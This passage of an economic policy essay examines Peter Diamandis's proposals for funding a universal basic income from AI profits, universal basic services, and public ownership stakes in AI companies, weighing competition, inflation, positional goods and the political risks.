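Diamandis's timetable supports Widerquist, because the payments begin in the valley, years before the cheap goods arrive. Even after the goods arrive, the extra money could push up rents in popular places, because robots can't add land there. Diamandis cites the $5 trillion the government spent in 18 months of the pandemic as evidence that the country can afford his plan. He doesn't mention that consumer prices rose 9.1 percent in the year to June 2022, although disrupted supply was partly to blame.

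### Cash or services

Universal basic services would avoid some of this problem by increasing the supply of what people need. The computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued for them in March 2026 on Diamandis's podcast, Moonshots, in the episode *UBI Before UHI, Solving Job Loss, and the Future of Work*. He suggested special economic zones full of apartment towers, AI that provided health care and teaching, and free electricity from data-centre owners for their neighbours. People would then need much less money.

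The guest was Andrew Yang, who campaigned for president in 2020 on a basic income of $1,000 a month and now thinks about $25,000 a year per person might be necessary. He supported better services but wanted cash first. He said the government can put money in bank accounts very quickly, while building residential towers would take months or years even if the land and permits were already secured. Local zoning rules also make it hard for the federal government to build more housing.

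Dave Blundin, a co-host and investor, worried that people who receive money without working soon lose the motivation to work. He preferred that the government pay half or three-quarters of the wages in new jobs. In the largest recent American cash trial, the effect was smaller than he feared. The trial, which OpenAI's Sam Altman helped to fund, took place in Illinois and Texas, according to an article on the Economic Security Project's website. A thousand people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Those who received $1,000 worked one to two hours less a week on average. But Diamandis's payment is three times as large and would not end after three years, so it could have a larger effect. The trial was also too small to show how such payments affect rents or wages.

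Diamandis hopes a competition can make services cheaper. The Abundance XPRIZE, the winning concept at an XPRIZE planning event in 2025, would challenge teams to supply a family of four with housing, food, water, electricity, internet access and transport for $1,000 a month. He wants this to happen between 2027 and 2029, with the price dropping to $250 a month once the main fall in prices is complete. A family with a basic income of $3,000 a month would have $2,000 left at the $1,000 price and $2,750 left at the $250 price.

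The first target is already very hard to meet, because the Department of Agriculture's cheapest food plan for a family of four costs about $1,000 a month by itself. The bundle also leaves out health care, which would use up some of the remaining $2,000.

In the spring of 2026 the prize still needed a benefactor. A winning entry would only demonstrate the idea. Diamandis expects governments to buy and subsidise the results on a large scale, which could take a long time. After SpaceShipOne won its prize in 2004, Virgin Galactic developed a larger craft from the technology but did not begin commercial flights until 2023.

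Diamandis supports giving people cash first and services later. On the podcast, he proposed cash for the next one to three years, with services arriving between about the third and eighth years. Yang called this very optimistic. Days later, in *UBI, UHI & The Race Between Utopia and Dystopia*, Diamandis (2026) presented the timetable as Yang's prediction.

Paying cash first is sensible because people who lose their wages can't wait for new housing. But for services to arrive by 2029, builders need land and permits now, while the government is also trying to find about $2 trillion a year for the payments. By November, Diamandis was betting on giving ordinary people a growing ownership stake in the AI economy (*You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, 2026).

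## Whether the gains would be widely shared

Diamandis's bet on ownership addresses a weakness in his forecast of cheaper living. Robots may cut the cost of a taxi ride, but passengers gain only if the company lowers its fares. Otherwise, the saving goes to its shareholders.

### Whether companies would lower their prices

Diamandis accepts in *From UBI to UHI (In 3 Steps)* that lower costs don't always lead to lower prices. He writes that mobile data and internet access have become more expensive over the past decade, even though the networks have become much cheaper to run, and that shareholders received the gains.

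He may have chosen a poor example. The official price index for communication, which covers devices as well as phone and internet services, has fallen 7 percent since 2016. But the cost of carrying data has fallen much more, so customers seem to have received only part of the benefit as lower bills.

Competition largely determines how much of a saving reaches customers. Diamandis expects five or ten driverless-taxi companies in every major market. If they pushed fares down to his lower figure for running costs, 20 cents a mile, the household in his example would pay $2,700 a year. If one company dominated the city and charged 60 cents, the household would pay $8,100. That is still $3,900 less than it spends today, but the company would keep the other $5,400 of the saving Diamandis promises.

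He wants the government to enforce competition, buy goods and services on a large scale, and possibly subsidise the Abundance XPRIZE bundle. Enforcing competition deals with the cause most directly, though it may be difficult for taxis, because the company with the most cars can offer the shortest waits and so attract the most passengers. Large-scale purchasing could work well in health care, where the government already pays many of the bills. A subsidy is riskier because, although it lowers what a family pays at first, a company without rivals can respond by raising its price.

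All of this requires an active government, but in August Diamandis wrote that the government should enable cheaper health care and then get out of the way. Removing some medical licensing rules might let new competitors in, although it would do nothing about a company that had already driven its competitors out.

### Whether the owners of AI would accept redistribution

These policies also require a government willing to act against the interests of very rich companies. Khosla attached a similar condition to his own forecast, telling Diamandis that abundance will come only if politics permits it. Diamandis describes AI as the most powerful industry in America and says it has shown that it can reshape regulations before they take effect. He presents the Automation Dividend as profit-sharing because he expects companies to fight anything that looks like a punishment. Calling it profit-sharing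 may help with voters, but companies would have to pay the same amount under any name.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues raise a more fundamental problem in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which is about AI in general and not about Diamandis. They argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and people can refuse. Once machines do most of this work, a government has less reason to listen to its citizens, even if they can still vote. A state that collected its revenue from automated companies and paid its citizens an allowance, as Diamandis proposes, would be in this position.

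Diamandis argues that the payments would also benefit the owners of AI, because automation would fund the dividend, and the support of people who received it after losing their jobs would keep politics calm enough for automation to continue. This gives owners a reason to pay as long as angry citizens can obstruct automation, as they can now. Diamandis reports that 71 percent of Americans oppose having a data centre built in their community, and that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed data centres, ordered audits of the requests to build them. Citizens may lose this leverage once the data centres are running and the police and army depend less on human recruits.

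That is a strong reason to legislate early. Norway's oil revenue is a rough parallel. The country was a democracy long before it found oil, and its institutions were strong enough to keep the revenue under public control. Schreiber, who wrote the MOSAIC plan with Diamandis, also wants policymakers to act now. In The Jerusalem Post, he argues that market forces alone would let employers keep the money they save on wages, and he wants a mechanism that is set up before a crisis and doesn't depend on goodwill.

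Diamandis is less consistent about timing. He urges Americans to act before the crisis forces a decision on them, but he also expects the severity of the crisis to create the political will to act. *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026) reported that nearly seven in ten Americans would already require AI companies to share their gains. Congress could use that support to pass a law now that would start payments only if job losses reached a set level, as Bores has proposed. People would then not have to argue for the payments after they had lost their bargaining power.

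### Goods that robots can't multiply

At Diamandis's Abundance Summit in 2026, Musk said that an economy 1,000 times larger would probably satisfy every want people can think of. This may be true of meals and clothes, but not of what economists call positional goods, whose value depends partly on other people not having them, such as lakeside houses or places at a famous university. If 100 families want the ten houses beside a lake and every family's income doubles, the families bid up the price and the ten richest still get the houses.

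Diamandis's answer to the scarcity of land is that remote services and driverless cars will make more places pleasant to live in. That would probably reduce competition for homes near city offices, but it wouldn't increase the amount of lakeside land. He has no similar answer for status, although he recognises that people care about it. He says the public distrusts technology companies partly because people watch the companies' leaders go from billionaires to trillionaires while their own pay stays flat.

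Musk became a trillionaire in June 2026, and he expects money to stop being relevant eventually (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'*). Even then, someone would have to decide who lived in lakeside houses, perhaps by lottery or through personal connections. As long as money matters, those houses will go to whoever has the most of it, so people who live on a fixed payment will lose out to people who own shares in AI companies, however cheap food becomes.

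### Countries without AI companies

Diamandis's spring essay is about the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. Other governments could still tax AI services sold to their residents, wherever the seller is based. MOSAIC's VAT would work this way in Israel.

Governments would have much more trouble taxing savings that companies make in other countries. If an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, Filipino workers lose their wages while the bank's profits rise in the United States. The Philippine government has no sale to tax, and it loses the income tax that the workers used to pay. Countries that export office work could therefore suffer some of the worst job losses and have the least money to deal with them.

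Cheap AI would still help these countries, perhaps more than it helps rich ones. Diamandis wants every child, including the poorest child in a slum, to have an excellent AI tutor, and medical advice from a phone is most useful where doctors are scarce. But the former call-centre worker would still need money for rent, and Diamandis's plan includes no transfers between countries. The American companies that replaced her would have no obligation to fund any.

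### Dependence and purpose

Someone who lives entirely on a government payment has little protection if the government cuts it. An employee with a bad employer can look for another job, but there is only one government to pay a basic income. Even without a cut, the payment could be too small if prices fall more slowly than Diamandis expects, or rise, and recipients would have no wage to make up the difference.

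Diamandis says more about purpose than about dependence. He writes that abundance solves "the Maslow problem" but not "the Frankl problem". The psychologist Abraham Maslow ranked human needs from food and safety upwards, and the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl wrote about the search for meaning. Diamandis suggests national service, exploration, science, art and community for people who no longer need to work. He also supports a shorter working week, partly because a job gives people identity and structure.

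These are reasonable suggestions, but he gives them one sentence in a long essay and doesn't estimate how many people they would occupy. The problem may be large. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time, yet they borrowed fewer library books. They were also very poor, so the study can't separate the effects of losing work from those of losing income. People might also cope better in a society where nobody expected them to have a job.

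National service would give people something useful to do, but they would still depend on the government for their income. Owning part of the economy would give them an income of their own.

### Shares in place of cheques

By November 2026 Diamandis was making this argument himself. He now distinguishes between renters, who receive a government cheque but own nothing that grows in value, and owners, who have a share of the machines. He describes the events of four days in October as the first serious attempt to give ordinary Americans a stake in the AI economy.

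On 18 October, the AI company Anthropic announced that it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, if its stockholders approved. The board could add another 2 percent each time the company's value rose by 50 percent above a baseline. The next day, Musk promised every American child one share of SpaceX. The shares would go into Trump Accounts, the tax-advantaged investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Two days later, President Trump said that companies building data centres should pay a dividend to their neighbours, but did not say how much.

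Diamandis compares the first two gifts with what Americans earn. Five percent of Anthropic is worth $75 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation, the lower of the two he cites. One SpaceX share for each of 72 million children came to $10.5 billion. Americans earned $15.7 trillion in wages and benefits in 2025, or about $43 billion a day, so the two gifts together equal roughly two days of pay.

His arithmetic is correct. At the higher valuation of $2 trillion, the total would be about two and a half days of American pay. Musk has since doubled his promise to two shares, one from SpaceX and one of his own. *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* (Lin, 2026) puts the new total at nearly $18 billion, or about $255 a child, which raises Diamandis's estimate from 2.0 to 2.2 days. The founders' pledges and other commitments would bring the share of Anthropic set aside for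 public purposes to about 20 percent, according to KSL's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. That would be worth about a week of American pay.

But only Musk's gift gives people shares. Anthropic will own its fund through a wholly owned company. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the money might go to non-profits or directly to "specific populations", and mentions helping workers harmed by AI as one possible use. Spending it this way may do more good than giving everyone an equal amount, since $75 billion is only about $220 for each American.

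Musk's gift has limits too. SpaceX will give shares to accounts that are currently active, and Lin reports that the company hasn't said whether this includes accounts that families have yet to claim. The government opened more than 60 million accounts automatically. Tiarsmith (2026) reports in *Trump Says Musk Is Giving SpaceX Stock To Millions Of Kids* that families claimed fewer than 1 percent of them in the first week. Children generally can't sell donated shares for five years or until the account's childhood period ends, whichever comes first. Adults who lose their jobs receive nothing from the gift. It spreads some of SpaceX's wealth but almost none of its control, since Musk keeps about 82 percent of the votes.

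Diamandis responds to the objection that the sums are small by saying that "a paycheck gets spent" while "shares compound". Musk has said he will give every child another share each year. A child who received one a year for 18 years, at a price that started at $127 and rose 7 percent annually, would have about $7,750 at the end. That would help, but it equals only two and a half months of the $3,000 payment. People also benefit from compounding only if they can keep their shares, and someone without a wage may have to sell them to buy food.

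Even much larger stakes would fall short. Diamandis cites a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would take half of each major AI company and create a fund that Sanders estimates would be worth $7 trillion. The dividend would start at just over $1,000 per American a year, about what a 5 percent payout would provide. At that rate, paying every adult $10,000 a year would require a $54 trillion fund. Any fund would also need someone to run it and a way to get dividends to households, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that two proposals for public stakes in AI had settled neither.

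The Alaska Permanent Fund, which Diamandis also uses as a model for ownership, shows how much the number of owners matters. It is worth $91.9 billion, more than a 5 percent stake in Anthropic at the lower valuation, and serves about 740,000 residents, or around $124,000 each.

His other model is the Homestead Act of 1862, which gave 160-acre plots of federal land to people willing to work them. About 1.6 million claims succeeded, covering roughly a tenth of the country. Joseph Blasi, a Rutgers University researcher who studies employee ownership, also wants citizens to have "homestead stakes" in AI, according to ImpactAlpha's *Joseph Blasi*. The comparison is apt in one respect, because the government gave away the most productive asset of its time. But it had taken much of that land from Native Americans, and two SpaceX shares would not support a family as a homestead could.

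Shares are also risky. A columnist in Jewish World Review, writing about Trump Accounts rather than Diamandis, argues that benefits work like insurance because they pay out when people most need them, while a fall in the market could leave a family unable to pay for college. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America* that SpaceX's share price fell about 13 percent between Musk's first promise and his second. AI shares may still be good insurance against the danger that companies replace workers and keep the savings as profit. Wages would then fall and prices would stay high, but the shares would become more valuable.

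Adding ownership to Diamandis's spring plan is useful because shares could protect people if prices didn't fall. In the spring, he relied on cash that would buy more as prices fell, and he stressed that the government wouldn't need to own AI. He still expects the government to pay everyone $3,000 a month once unrest arrives, the same sum he recommended a few months earlier, but he now calls this the renter's path. OpenAI's Sam Altman has changed his mind in a similar way. He once funded a trial of cash payments and now prefers what he calls universal basic wealth, according to Saunders in *AIPolitics 20*.

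The change is larger in principle than in practice, because the stakes on offer are so small that people who lose their wages will need cash for many years. Most of Diamandis's earlier plan would have to remain in place.

### How inevitable the outcome is

In the spring essay, Diamandis writes that universal high income is "an arithmetically inevitable outcome" if the steps happen in the right order and the country builds the mechanisms. But he also warns that the fall in prices "must be steered" because it won't automatically reach the people who need it most.

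If living costs halve and a payment stays the same, the payment buys twice as much. That arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that costs will halve or that people will receive the payment. Taxi fares will fall as far as Diamandis expects only if regulators preserve competition. Cheap houses need land that local councils have agreed to open for building. Congress would have to start the payments and keep making them through the valley, when Diamandis expects public anger to peak, and any later Congress could reverse the decision.

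If the plan needs five such decisions, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of going the right way, all five will go right only about a third of the time. The decisions probably aren't independent, since a government capable of introducing a basic income might also be good at enforcing competition. The odds could therefore be better, but success would still be far from inevitable.

Diamandis calls the remaining difficulties engineering problems and says such problems have solutions. Engineers may well learn to print a house for $80,000, but a town can still refuse to allow it. Governments would have to do the steering, and in November Diamandis gave the current period the maximum score for public distrust, citing a Pew survey in which only 17 percent of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time.

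The best argument for his turn to ownership may be that a government can end a monthly payment by passing a budget, but would have to seize people's property to take back their shares. For now, though, those shares are worth about $255 per child.
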